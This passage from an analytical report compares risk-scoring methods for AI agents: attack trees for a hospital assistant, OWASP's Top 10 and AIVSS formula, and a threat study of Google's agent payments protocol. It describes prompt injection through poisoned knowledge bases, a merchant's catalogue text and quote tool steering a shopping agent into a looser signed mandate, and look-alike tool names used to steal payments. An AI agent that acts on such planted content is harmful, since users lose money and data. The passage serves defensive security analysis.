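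The simpler study also distinguishes four harms within the same goal and scores each by multiplying likelihood by impact. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness gets 4 × 5 = 20, corrupted medication advice 4 × 4 = 16, unauthorised procedures 3 × 4 = 12, and confusion between patients' records 3 × 3 = 9. The CVSS version gives all four the same impact, although a wrong diagnosis of sepsis can kill and a mix-up between records is often reversible. Adding CVSS made the ratings coarser, although Nagaraja and Bahsi had hoped it would make them more granular.

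The simpler ratings could still be wrong. They are the researchers' own judgements, and the researchers had not yet carried out their plan to check them with clinicians and security practitioners. Nobody attacked a working version of the assistant either, so neither ranking has been compared with what attackers can do.

### Shared choke points

A choke point is a step that several attack paths share, so one control there could obstruct all of them. Nagaraja and Bahsi name authentication, the orchestrator's control logic and the connections to tools as typical examples. Prompt injection is in all three trees. Weak authentication is even more common, since the same borrowed flaw is a precondition for ten of the 15 branches.

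Strengthening authentication alone would not change seven of those ten scores. Weak authentication is one of five preconditions shared by all seven branches for disrupting access, and another, program interfaces that accept unlimited requests, is just as easy to exploit. The attacker would switch to that one, leaving the first stage's exploitability at 3.89. A team has to repair both weaknesses before any of these seven scores can fall. A list of separate flaws wouldn't show this dependence, so the trees are valuable here even though the scores are nearly identical.

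### Four ways to harden the prompt-injection path

Nagaraja and Bahsi represent each control as a change to one or more CVSS values. Multi-factor authentication, for example, raises the privileges needed to hijack an account from Low to High, which lowers that step's score from 2.84 to 1.23. They then compare four sets of controls. The goal's impact stays the same throughout.

| What the hospital hardens | Controls | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Score | Cost level |
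|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| One major precondition | Ties sessions to known devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| All preconditions | Adds multi-factor login, short-lived sessions, narrower permissions for users and keys, stronger encryption | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Execution only | Normalises prompts, marks off untrusted text, restricts attempts to override instructions | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
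| Both stages | All the precondition controls, plus human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Tying sessions to known devices makes it harder to get in through a hijacked machine, the easiest route. The score falls only to 6.5 because the next easiest route is a hijacked account or a malicious user. Hardening every precondition lowers the score to 5.3, and controls on execution alone lower it to 5.9.

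The results differ slightly for orchestration errors. Hardening the main preconditions gives a score of 6.5, while hardening all of them, hardening execution alone and hardening both stages each give 5.3. Execution controls include a list of permitted tasks and checks that the orchestrator performs them in the right order. These controls cost 2 to 4 on the researchers' scale, compared with 3 to 4 for securing every precondition, so they look like the better choice.

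The cost scale makes such comparisons difficult, though. It runs from 1, a minor configuration change, to 4, an organisation-wide programme, and accounts for engineering effort, infrastructure, operations and inconvenience to users. Nagaraja and Bahsi set out to find which controls reduce exploitability most per unit of cost, but the levels only record an order, so dividing by them isn't meaningful. The table also gives a range for each set of controls instead of a total. Hardening every precondition takes six controls and is rated 2–3, while hardening one takes a single control and is rated 3.

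Each of the three execution controls raises attack complexity to High, the maximum value, so using more than one doesn't lower the score further, although in practice an attacker might get past one control and fail at the next. The hospital could therefore choose only the cheapest, marking off untrusted text at cost level 1, and get the full reduction from 7.5 to 5.9. But no language model reliably obeys such markings, so a hospital that relied on this control alone would probably be much less safe than the score suggests.

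Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude monitoring and logging from the scores because these controls limit the damage after an attack instead of making the attack harder to carry out. This keeps the calculation clear, but a hospital that chose controls by score alone would never choose monitoring or logging.

### When one locked door makes the other look harder

The rule for ties can lower a score even when an attacker's easiest route hasn't changed. Suppose an attacker can get in through a hijacked laptop or a stolen password, both with Low complexity, and then must carry out an injection with an exploitability of 2.84. If both ways in are at least that easy, the path's exploitability is also 2.84. If the hospital then protects its laptops so that hijacking one has High complexity, the preconditions are tied at one Low and one High, so the rule rates the injection High too. The injection's exploitability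 falls to 1.62, and the path's score drops from 6.5 to 5.3.

An attacker with a stolen password faces the same obstacles as before, so the score should still be 6.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi give a similar example and call the rule "conservative". A conservative assumption in risk assessment normally overstates the danger, but this one understates it because higher complexity means lower exploitability.

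Counting ties as Low would solve only part of the problem. If the hospital had three ways in and protected two of them, the majority would have High complexity, and the score would fall even though the third stayed open. When ties count as High, adding a weakness can also lower the score. Suppose a system has one Low-complexity way in and a path exploitability of 2.84. Adding a second way in that is difficult to use creates a tie, so the injection's complexity becomes High and the path's exploitability falls to 1.62.

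A better rule would score each entry point together with the execution step that follows it, then take the easiest complete route. Recalculating the four hardening scenarios for prompt injection and the four for orchestration errors this way leaves all eight scores unchanged, because either the preconditions or an explicit execution control determines the result in each case. The published comparison of controls therefore doesn't depend on the faulty rule, but the rule could easily mislead another team that applied the method to a system with two or three entry points.

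### Long paths and single hard steps

Taking the minimum over required steps affects the published conclusions more directly. A path with one step of exploitability 3.89 gets the same value as a path with ten such steps, even though an attacker on the longer path could fail at any of the ten.

Other work on attack trees uses different rules for different quantities. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) includes a small tree in which an attacker can succeed either through one step with a 7% chance or through two steps with chances of 95% and 1%. Multiplying the two gives 0.95%, so the one-step attack is more likely to succeed. The minimum rule would give the two-step attack almost the same score, 1%, because the first step is nearly certain to work. The rule is most misleading when several steps are about equally hard. If a path has five steps and each works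 half the time, the chance of completing it is about 3%, but the minimum is 50%.

The minimum rule works for measuring skill. *ATM* (2023) rates the skill an attack needs by its most demanding step, since someone who can manage that step can manage the rest. Nagaraja and Bahsi, however, use exploitability to approximate likelihood, which also depends on the number of steps.

Their advice about spending depends on this choice. Once the hospital has hardened every precondition, human approval of high-impact actions doesn't improve the score, because the preconditions are already at 1.62. They present this as a way to avoid "double-paying" for controls, but accept that approval may still be worthwhile as a safeguard. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting in and then a 50% chance of carrying out the injection, or 10% overall. If approval halves the second chance, the overall chance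 falls to 5%. Under the minimum rule, it would be 20% with or without approval.

### An attacker who never logs in

The prompt-injection tree's structure is a more serious problem than its arithmetic. The tree requires an attacker to control the prompt channel, through one of the five preconditions, before attempting direct or indirect injection. But an attacker who plants an instruction in an outside medical knowledge base doesn't need a clinician's password or laptop, because the orchestrator fetches the text itself, just as the company assistant retrieves a supplier's poisoned invoice.

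In their simpler study, Nagaraja and Bahsi give indirect injection a different precondition, requiring only that the system use outside resources without sanitising what they return. Treating knowledge-base poisoning as a separate route, with its published exploitability of 3.89, changes the comparison of controls.

| What the hospital hardens | Published score | Score with knowledge-base poisoning as a separate route |
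|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| One major precondition | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| All preconditions | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Execution only | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Both stages | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Multi-factor login and device checks no longer lower the path's score, because the attacker bypasses them. Controls on execution are now the better choice if only one group is hardened, and adding human approval to the precondition controls now makes a large difference. Poisoning the knowledge base may be harder than its published value suggests, but even if its complexity were rated High, hardening all preconditions would give a score of 5.9, no better than hardening execution alone.

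The advice to secure the preconditions first therefore depends on where the engineer draws one line in the tree. The corrected version is more realistic in light of EchoLeak, where the attacker only needed to send an email.

### Large bills and endless loops

Nagaraja and Bahsi admit that CVSS 3.1 can't express runaway costs or tool loops, so they include such attacks under disrupting access and assign the usual High loss of availability, which gives an agent loop a score of 7.5. If the loop leaves the service running and only produces an enormous bill, that score is based on an outage that never happened. An analyst recording the actual effects in CVSS would enter no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the score would be 0.

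If they move to CVSS 4.0, they expect to keep the same trees and combining rules and replace only the weights at the bottom. This would be harder than they expect because version 4.0 has no separate exploitability formula with weights to replace, so they would need a new way to score and combine the steps. Its more detailed metrics would also help little if the new method still took the maximum over alternatives, because a single easy route would still hide the differences among the others.

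## OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

Nagaraja and Bahsi used attack trees to include the hospital's architecture in the score. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is simpler. An analyst scores a flaw with CVSS, grades ten features of the agent that contains it, and uses the grades to raise the score. OWASP also publishes ranked lists of AI risks, which readers can use without scoring anything themselves.

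### Three ranked lists

OWASP updated its Top 10 for language-model applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vector stores, and improper output handling.

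Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. ReversingLabs reports that for this edition the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and built classifiers that could sort 6,639 of them. According to Cyber Security News, the practitioners' vote still counted for roughly 75% of the ranking.

The vote and the incident record sometimes differed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection came first for the third time despite relatively few recorded incidents. Misinformation was much higher in the record than in the vote, and it rose from ninth place to seventh, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. In the project's announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says the vote and the record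 match most clearly on excessive agency, meaning agents with more power than they need.

It isn't clear which kind of evidence deserves more weight, because practitioners may vote for the attacks they have read most about, and the record leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. EchoLeak, for example, would have been easy to miss because a victim would have seen at most a broken image.

OWASP (2025) credits hundreds of experts with shaping its second list, the Top 10 for agentic applications, published in December 2025. The third is the AIVSS project's list of ten core risks, ordered by how severe experts judged them to be. OWASP describes the agentic Top 10 as largely based on the AIVSS risks, but the two orders differ considerably. Hijacking an agent's goal is first on the agentic list, while the corresponding AIVSS risk, goal and instruction manipulation, is last.

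All three rankings are the same for every reader because they use no information about the reader's system. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in the 2026 language-model list, and Invicti reports that the entry now explicitly covers programs that automatically load links in a model's answer. The EchoLeak attack used such a link to get data out of Copilot. A team building a similar assistant and following the list would start with prompt injection, where that attack began, but would address improper output handling last. A team whose product displays only plain text could reasonably keep it in last place.

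### From a CVSS score to an AIVSS score

Ken Huang, who proposed MAESTRO, also leads the AIVSS project. In March he announced version 0.8, which appears to be the latest (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). An analyst starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and grades each of ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full).

| Factor | What earns the full grade |
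|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts in production or critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services or databases |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive its planning and use of tools |
| Context | It bases decisions on a wide range of signals from its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies a great deal, with weak guardrails |
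| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action |
| Persistence | It keeps long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | It can take on different roles or cross between customers' accounts |
| Multi-agent | It works in complex arrangements with other agents |
| Self-modification | It can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

If *C* is the CVSS score, *F* the sum of the ten grades, *T* the threat multiplier and *M* the mitigation factor, then

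AIVSS = (*C* + (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit. OWASP justifies the high default by arguing that prompt injections are often plain language that needs no compiling, and that attackers increasingly use AI to turn a published demonstration into a working attack. The mitigation factor is 1 (the default) for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial controls, and 0.67 for strong, tested controls that work reliably.

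The term (10 − *C*) is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum, and the agent's features close part of it. Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 3.0, the multiplier is 0.97 and there are no controls. In an agent with a factor sum of 2, the score is

3.0 + 7.0 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 4.4.

In an agent with a factor sum of 8, it is

3.0 + 7.0 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 8.4.

For a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0, the same change in the agent raises the OWASP score only from 9.2 to 9.8. The factors therefore have the most influence on the scores of flaws with low CVSS scores.

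If all the findings share the same factors and multipliers, they stay in CVSS order, but the gaps between their scores shrink. Writing *k* for *F*/10 × *T*, the score before mitigation is (1 − *k*) × *C* + 10 × *k*, which rises with *C* as long as *k* is below 1. With a factor sum of 8, the six-point gap between CVSS scores of 3.0 and 9.0 becomes 1.3 points. If all ten factors are at their maximum and attackers are exploiting every flaw, *k* is 1 and every flaw scores 10.

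AIVSS can rank flaws differently from CVSS when their factor sums differ. A flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 9 scores 9.4, while one with a CVSS score of 8.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 2 scores 8.4. This could help a company decide which of several agents to repair first. It helps less with ranking flaws in the same agent, at least if the factors describe the agent rather than the flaw. In version 0.5, OWASP told analysts to calculate one factor sum for each agent, independent of any particular flaw. In version 0.8, it asks them to grade the factors again for each flaw, although most of the definitions still describe the agent as a whole.

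The formula can also give harmless flaws high scores. A flaw that causes no loss has a CVSS score of 0, but in an agent with a factor sum of 8, its AIVSS score is 7.8, which is rated High. An autonomous agent may well be dangerous, but a harmless flaw isn't evidence of that. OWASP's reporting format accepts a CVSS score of 0, and the formula makes no exception for it.

### The mitigation factor decides the band

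AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS. The sum inside the brackets can't exceed 10, so a flaw with partial controls can't score above 8.3 (High), and one with strong controls can't score above 6.7 (Medium). The analyst's choice among three descriptions of the controls therefore limits how severe a rating the flaw can get.

In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker makes an agent infect a company's internal systems. The risk scores 9.9 with no mitigation, 8.2 with partial mitigation and 6.6 with strong mitigation. The last two scores are below the CVSS score of 9.4, although OWASP describes CVSS as the "baseline risk floor". The lower scores may be reasonable, because a control that works should reduce the risk. But they mean that the mitigation grade can affect the score more than any of the ten factors, and OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation provisional until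 organisations report how well their controls work.

The threat multiplier has much less effect on severe flaws because it applies only to the part added to the CVSS score. Without a known exploit, the tool-misuse flaw's score would fall from 9.9 to 9.7. Most catalogued vulnerabilities have no known exploit, so this affects many ordinary flaws. An analyst who wanted the absence of an exploit to count for more would have to record it in the CVSS score as well, which would count it twice.

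### Two versions and ten examples

Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum instead:

AIVSS = (*C* + *F*)/2 × *T*

Under this formula, each additional point of the factor sum adds about half a point to the AIVSS score, whatever the CVSS score. A CVSS 9.0 flaw in an agent with a factor sum of 2 gets 5.3, and so does a CVSS 3.0 flaw in an agent with a factor sum of 8. Averaging can therefore make a severe flaw in a simple agent look less serious. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker plants code in a software library and takes over the machine the agent runs on. The CVSS score is 9.3, but the factor sum is only 1.0 because the attack hardly depends on the agent's abilities, so the AIVSS score is 5.0.

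Version 0.8 fixes this because the agent's features can only raise a score. In both versions, OWASP illustrates the system with one scenario for each core risk. The table follows the order of the project's list, and its last column comes from a December 2025 survey of contributors.

| Core risk | v0.5 score | CVSS in v0.8 | Factor sum in v0.8 | v0.8 score | Place in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
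| Tool misuse | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Upper middle |
| Access control violation | 7.6 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | First |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | Low |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 7.2 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Upper middle |
| Identity impersonation | 6.3 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | Middle |
| Memory and context manipulation | 5.7 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | Upper middle |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | 5.8 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Near the top |
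| Supply-chain risk | 5.0 | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Middle |
| Untraceability | 4.8 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | Low |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 3.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | Near the top |

The scores rose partly because of the new formula and partly because OWASP rated some factors higher. The supply-chain scenario is essentially the same in both versions, but its factor sum went from 1.0 to 6.5. In version 0.5, OWASP treated the agent as merely the victim of a conventional attack. In version 0.8, it gave full marks for autonomy, tools, identity and three other factors. Both readings are defensible, but a scale meant to measure a property of the system shouldn't depend on which one the scorer chooses.

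The version 0.5 scores put the risks in the same order as the list, except for two pairs of adjacent risks. This agreement isn't evidence that the scores are right, because they were meant to reproduce an order that the experts had already chosen. OWASP writes that the factor sums in that version were "adjusted to align with the specified risk ranking".

The version 0.8 scores don't separate the ten risks well. CVSS alone puts three scenarios in the Critical band, three in High, three in Medium and one in Low. After the adjustment for the agent, seven are Critical and three are High. The range of scores shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.9.

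The adjustment barely changes the order of OWASP's own ten example scenarios, although OWASP says it can "significantly reshuffle" the order of findings. It breaks a tie at 9.4 and moves cascading failures ahead of identity impersonation. The order is otherwise the same as under CVSS, which doesn't require the hundred grades used for the adjustment.

The survey is a more independent check, and it doesn't support the scores very well. Contributors ranked goal manipulation near the top, while AIVSS puts it last. This is partly because contributors judged the whole class of attack, while the score is for a mild scenario in which an assistant gives inaccurate answers. The score would have been far higher if OWASP had chosen a scenario in which an attacker redirects an agent with access to a company's bank account. The scores for the 56 attacks on language models had the same weakness, since each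 score depended on an imagined system.

The survey averages for the ten risks were also close together, differing by at most 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as a sign that the risks are tightly connected. It could equally mean that the contributors disagreed, since two people who rank ten risks in exactly opposite orders give all ten the same average.

### Arithmetic on grades

The factor grades are ordinal, so they record that full autonomy is more than partial autonomy but not how much more. Adding the grades assumes that this difference equals the difference between partial memory and none, which nobody has shown.

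The one reversal of the CVSS order in OWASP's examples depends on counting a "partial" grade as 0.5, and nothing in the definition of "partial" favours 0.5 over 0.4. Cascading failures have six full grades and four partial ones, while identity impersonation has seven full grades and one partial one. If "partial" counted as 0.4, cascading failures would score 9.24 and impersonation 9.27, restoring the CVSS order.

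OWASP warns that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It tells analysts not to average the scores of several findings and to treat scores within a band as equivalent. But these warnings only cover how people use the finished score. The formula itself has the same problem, because it adds ordinal grades and multiplies the sum by 10 minus the CVSS score.

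Using bands also makes the boundaries more important. In the goal-manipulation example, OWASP gives the full grade for self-modification because the agent changes its own goals. But OWASP's definitions reserve that grade for agents that alter their tools or control flow or execute code, and give the partial grade to those that can only change their prompts or configuration. The partial grade seems to fit this example better, and it would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7, moving the finding from High to Medium. OWASP is also working on a version of SSVC, the decision tree, to turn the bands into decisions about what to fix.

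CVSS has faced similar criticism. *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argued that version 3 had no formal or empirical justification for the weights in its formula or for the way it combines them. Version 4.0 partly addresses this, because its scores come from experts' comparisons of whole sets of flaws. Those comparisons can justify the order of the scores, but they can't justify treating a score of 8 as twice as far from the maximum as a score of 9, as AIVSS does.

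The objection applies to architecture-based ranking too. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that the common practice of grading likelihood and impact and looking up the combination in a table can give the smaller risk a higher rating, especially when the more likely events are less harmful. Suppose a company grades probabilities above 50% and losses above $500,000 as High, and anything lower as Low. A 10% chance of losing $650,000 has one High grade and is rated Medium, with an expected loss of $65,000. A 37% chance of losing $380,000 has two Low grades and is rated Low, although its expected loss is about $141,000.

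One reply is to use logarithmic scales, as E. S. Levine proposed in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012). If each grade of likelihood and each grade of impact represents ten times the one below it, adding the two grades ranks risks roughly by expected loss. This works because probability and loss are quantities that people can estimate. It's hard to see what quantity "partial" self-modification would represent, so AIVSS would need new definitions to use this method.

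A second reply is that many comparisons don't depend on the spacing of the grades. OWASP's tool-misuse example has a higher CVSS score than its cascading-failure example and at least as high a grade on every factor, so it ranks higher however much "partial" counts. An analyst can trust comparisons like this one. Comparisons are doubtful when one finding is worse on some factors and better on others, which is also when people most want a formula to decide.

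### What the ten factors leave out

The factors capture facts about an agent that a CVSS score often misses. A company assistant that needs approval for every email is safer than one that sends emails by itself, and the autonomy grade reflects this. The tools grade distinguishes an agent that can only read from one that can change a database. Persistence matters because malicious text in long-term memory can affect many later sessions.

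None of the factors covers where untrusted data enters, which trust boundary it crosses or whether the agent can read anything confidential. The tools factor partly covers external communication, but no factor covers the other two capabilities in Willison's lethal trifecta. Adding the grades also hides which capabilities an agent combines. An agent with full grades only for autonomy, tools, language, context and persistence gets the same factor sum as one with full grades only for the other five, although an attacker could do quite different things with the two agents.

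Suppose an analyst applies AIVSS to the supplier's poisoned invoice. The analyst gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.0 and grades the assistant 1 for autonomy, tools, language, non-determinism and persistence, 0.5 for context and opacity, and 0 for the rest. The factors sum to 6, and the AIVSS score is 8.7. The company then considers three changes.

| Change | Effect on the attack | Factor sum | AIVSS score |
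|---|---|---|---|
| None | The supplier receives confidential passages | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Stop filing suppliers' attachments automatically | The invoice no longer reaches the document store by itself | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Limit the email tool to in-house addresses | The supplier can't receive the email | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| Require a person to approve every email | Someone has a chance to notice the theft | 5.0 | 8.5 |

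The first change blocks the attacker's way in and the second blocks the way out, but neither changes the factors much. The third change affects the score most, even though it relies on a busy employee reading each email carefully.

This comparison holds the CVSS score and the mitigation factor fixed, but a good analyst would adjust them. Once the supplier can't receive the email, the loss of confidentiality in the CVSS score should fall. The analyst could also grade the controls as partial, which would bring the original 8.7 down to 7.3. But to know that either adjustment is justified, the analyst has to trace the invoice on the diagram through the store and the model to the email tool, so the score mainly records what the analyst has already found there.

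Version 0.8 of OWASP's AIVSS lists detailed knowledge of the system's data flows among the prerequisites for scoring, and suggests using MAESTRO to find the risks first. It also advises reassessing an agent whenever someone adds a tool, a memory store or an outside connection. Its most useful advice is to restrict the agent, instead of concentrating on the flaw, when a finding has a low CVSS score and a high AIVSS score. This makes sense for prompt injection, which nobody can fully patch, but less so for an ordinary bug in the agent's code, which a patch would remove however autonomous the agent is.

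Researchers have already applied AIVSS to agents that make payments. *CORTEX* (2025) adds context to a score in a different way. It starts from incidents in the AI Incident Database, sorts failures into 29 groups and multiplies likelihood by impact. It then adjusts the result for regulation, technical exposure and where the system is used, and runs simulations to produce a range of scores, which shows uncertainty better than a single decimal. CORTEX also covers likelihood and legal consequences, which AIVSS mostly leaves out. But it needs many more estimates, and simulating them thousands of times doesn't make them more accurate. An analyst who has overlooked the mail rule that files suppliers' invoices will underestimate the exposure in either system.

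## Agent payments: the same threats under five architectures

An analyst needs an architectural analysis to use AIVSS well, and *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026), from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, combines the two. It lists 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's rules for AI agents that buy things on people's behalf. It identifies which threats apply to each of five ways of building a payment system, then scores each threat separately for every architecture in which it applies.

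### Five roles and two signed mandates

Google published the first version of AP2 in 2025 and *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* in April 2026. Version 0.2 defines five roles, and one company can play several of them.

| Role | Job | Can a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase | Expected |
| Merchant | Supplies the checkout and verifies that the agent may buy these items | Optional |
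| Credential provider | Verifies that the agent may pay and issues a payment credential for the purchase | Optional |
| Merchant's payment processor | Verifies that the credential covers this checkout and processes the payment | Optional |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are approving and obtains their consent | Forbidden |

Google treats any agent in these roles as a potential attacker, so AP2 relies on signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the shopping agent may buy particular items, and a payment mandate proves to the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. The merchant signs the finished checkout first, and both mandates contain a hash of it, a short value that changes if anyone alters the checkout. A payment mandate for a $50 camera therefore fails verification if someone attaches it to the checkout for a $500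 camera.

A user who is present for the purchase approves the finished, or *closed*, mandates directly. To let the agent buy on its own, the user instead approves *open* mandates, which contain limits such as a maximum price or a list of permitted sellers. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the other parties verify that the purchase is within the limits.

The signatures protect the mandates but not the information the agent used to write them. Google's specification doesn't cover the product catalogue, the format of messages between the roles, or how the agent works out what the user wants. An attacker who can influence any of these may not need to forge a signature.

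In one of the attacks that Aviv and colleagues built, a user asks a shopping agent for a camera costing no more than $50 and leaves. One of the agent's sub-agents compares the proposed mandates with the user's request. It used to flag any price above the limit, but a software update changed its instructions, and it now accepts exceptions that the context seems to justify. The merchant supplies that context by writing in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom and that the payee will be decided at checkout. The merchant's quote tool then returns a price range of $50 to $80 and no payee, which the agent turns into an open mandate to pay anyone up to $80.

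The trusted surface shows the user the $80 ceiling and the missing payee restriction but presents both as leeway for a $50 purchase. The user approves, and the merchant later charges $80. Every signature is valid, and the charge is within the signed limits.

The user could have refused, so this attack partly depends on persuasion. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum and reject any maximum above the user's limit. They also want ordinary code to enforce the alarm rule, so that a merchant can't persuade a language model to ignore it.

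### What counts as a different architecture

AP2 doesn't specify how many agents a company uses or how those agents connect to their tools. Aviv and colleagues describe five architectures, and in all of them the shopping agent and the merchant's agent exchange messages through Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol.

| Architecture | How it works | A risk it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents | One shopping agent deals with one merchant agent, without MCP | The baseline |
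| Separate tool servers | Each agent has its own MCP server, and the servers share nothing | Malicious tool descriptions mislead an agent |
| Sub-agents | Each side divides its work among several agents | A malicious sub-agent influences the others |
| Marketplace | One visible seller passes orders to merchants behind it | The signed records don't identify the merchant responsible |
| Shared tool server | Both sides use the same MCP server | Data from one side reaches the other through the server |

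To count as distinct, an architecture must add a trust boundary between roles, a shared data store, a new place where tools run, or a route by which a break-in reaches a different set of roles. It must also expose at least one threat that the architectures already on the list don't. A system with both sub-agents and separate tool servers counts as a combination of two architectures, not a new one, because Aviv and colleagues found no threat in it that wasn't already present in one of the two.

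This rule keeps the list short, but it counts individual threats instead of whole attacks. The camera attack needs both a sub-agent with altered instructions and a merchant's tool that returns a misleading quote. A system with only sub-agents or only separate tool servers has just one of these. A company with the combined system could find each threat under one of the two architectures and still miss the attack, because it would have to connect the threats itself.

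### A threat that needs a shared tool server

Aviv and colleagues describe each threat with five elements: actor, surface, capability, architecture and goal. They define four kinds of actor (users, merchants, developers or operators, and outsiders), 11 surfaces where an attack can take effect, 14 kinds of access and six goals. They also list four kinds of knowledge that make an attack easier but aren't enough to carry one out. Across the five architectures, this allows 18,480 combinations. Most would make no sense, so they searched for threats with MAESTRO's layers and used the five elements to describe what they found.

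The architecture determines whether a threat is possible and how far it reaches. Single-agent architectures have no MCP server to attack. In the others, an attacker who takes over an MCP server can influence one side of the sale if the buyer and seller use separate servers, or both sides if they share one.

A few threats exist only because of the sharing. For example, the two sides may read or change a transaction in the wrong order and end up with conflicting records, or one side's cached data may leak to the other. The most detailed example is an attack in which a merchant poses as a party with more authority.

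A camera store and its largest competitor sell through the same payments platform. Shopping agents, merchants' agents and the credential provider all reach their tools through a shared MCP layer. The competitor runs one of the tool servers on this layer, which is normal for a merchant there. The credential provider authorizes each call based on the channel it arrives on. The competitor's channel looks legitimate, so the provider can't detect that a merchant is requesting an operation reserved for someone else.

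The competitor also needs the details of a real transaction. It registers a tool called "checkout.quote_v2", which resembles the genuine "checkout.quote", and some shopping agents send their requests to it. It returns correct quotes, so nobody notices, but each request reveals the transaction's identifier, the amount and the credential provider's reference. The competitor then calls the provider with a real identifier. The provider carries out the reserved operation, and the audit log records only the platform's name.

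| Element | In this attack |
|---|---|
| Actor | A merchant on the platform |
| Surface | The MCP channel |
| Capability | Operating one tool server and calling others on the shared layer |
| Architecture | Shared tool server |
| Goal | An unauthorised payment |

If each party had its own isolated server, the competitor couldn't reach the provider's tools this way. A company that has to share the layer can tie each tool name to one server and require every call to include a signed record of the caller's identity, role and transaction.

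The attack also goes beyond the architecture's definition. Aviv and colleagues define a shared tool server as one used by the shopping agent and the merchant's agent, but here the credential provider uses it too. They call this a "generalized" version of the same architecture, though under their own rule, a break-in that reaches a different set of roles could justify a sixth architecture. A company whose shared server has no connection to the credential provider could wrongly conclude from the architecture's label that this attack applies to it.

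### Eight threats in the High band

Aviv and colleagues scored the threats with version 0.5 of AIVSS. They assumed that a working exploit existed for every threat and that the company had added no controls of its own, so the scores measure inherent risk. Eight of the 48 threats scored High in at least one architecture. The team built five demonstrations that cover all eight.

| High threat | What goes wrong | Architecture in the demonstration |
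|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning before signing | Catalogue text or tool results shape the mandate | Sub-agents with separate tool servers |
| Manipulation of tool arguments | A tool's data loosen the limits in the mandate | The same |
| Drift in a sub-agent's prompt | An update weakens a sub-agent's safety check | The same |
| Confusion between tool servers | Requests go to a server with a similar tool name | Shared tool server |
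| Confusion about the caller's role | A merchant calls operations reserved for others | Shared tool server |
| Failure to separate tenants | One merchant obtains another's customer credentials | Marketplace |
| Downgrade of the protocol | A look-alike address makes the agent use version 0.1 | Any |
| Poisoned risk data | A fraudster's agent reports its own transaction as low-risk | Any |

The choice of formula strongly influenced this list. Version 0.5 averages the CVSS score and the factor sum, so with the 0.97 multiplier, the two must total at least 14.4 for a threat to score 7.0. A threat with a factor sum of 4 therefore can't be High, even if its CVSS score is 10.

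The theft of a signing key isn't among the eight, although it could let an attacker sign mandates in someone else's name. Aviv and colleagues usually give such attacks no points for unpredictable behaviour or self-modification, because the attacker doesn't need to fool a model. This is a sensible use of OWASP's definitions, but the customer loses the same amount of money whether or not a model was fooled. A bank that fixed only the High threats could put off some serious conventional ones.

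The assumption about exploits can also change a threat's severity band. Context poisoning scores 7.2, but it would score 6.7, or Medium, with the 0.91 multiplier that OWASP suggests in version 0.5 for threats with no known exploit. The higher multiplier is fair for context poisoning, because Aviv and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration of prompt injection against an AP2-style shopping agent, but it is harder to justify for an attack that nobody has tried.

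### Replay and poisoning under two versions of AIVSS

Mandate replay means using an authorisation more often than the user intended. An attacker might present a closed mandate twice, or use one open mandate for several purchases. Google forbids a shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. But the agent may be the attacker, so the parties that verify mandates also have to check for reuse.

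With single agents, the reuse happens one purchase at a time. Replay has a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4.0, which gives

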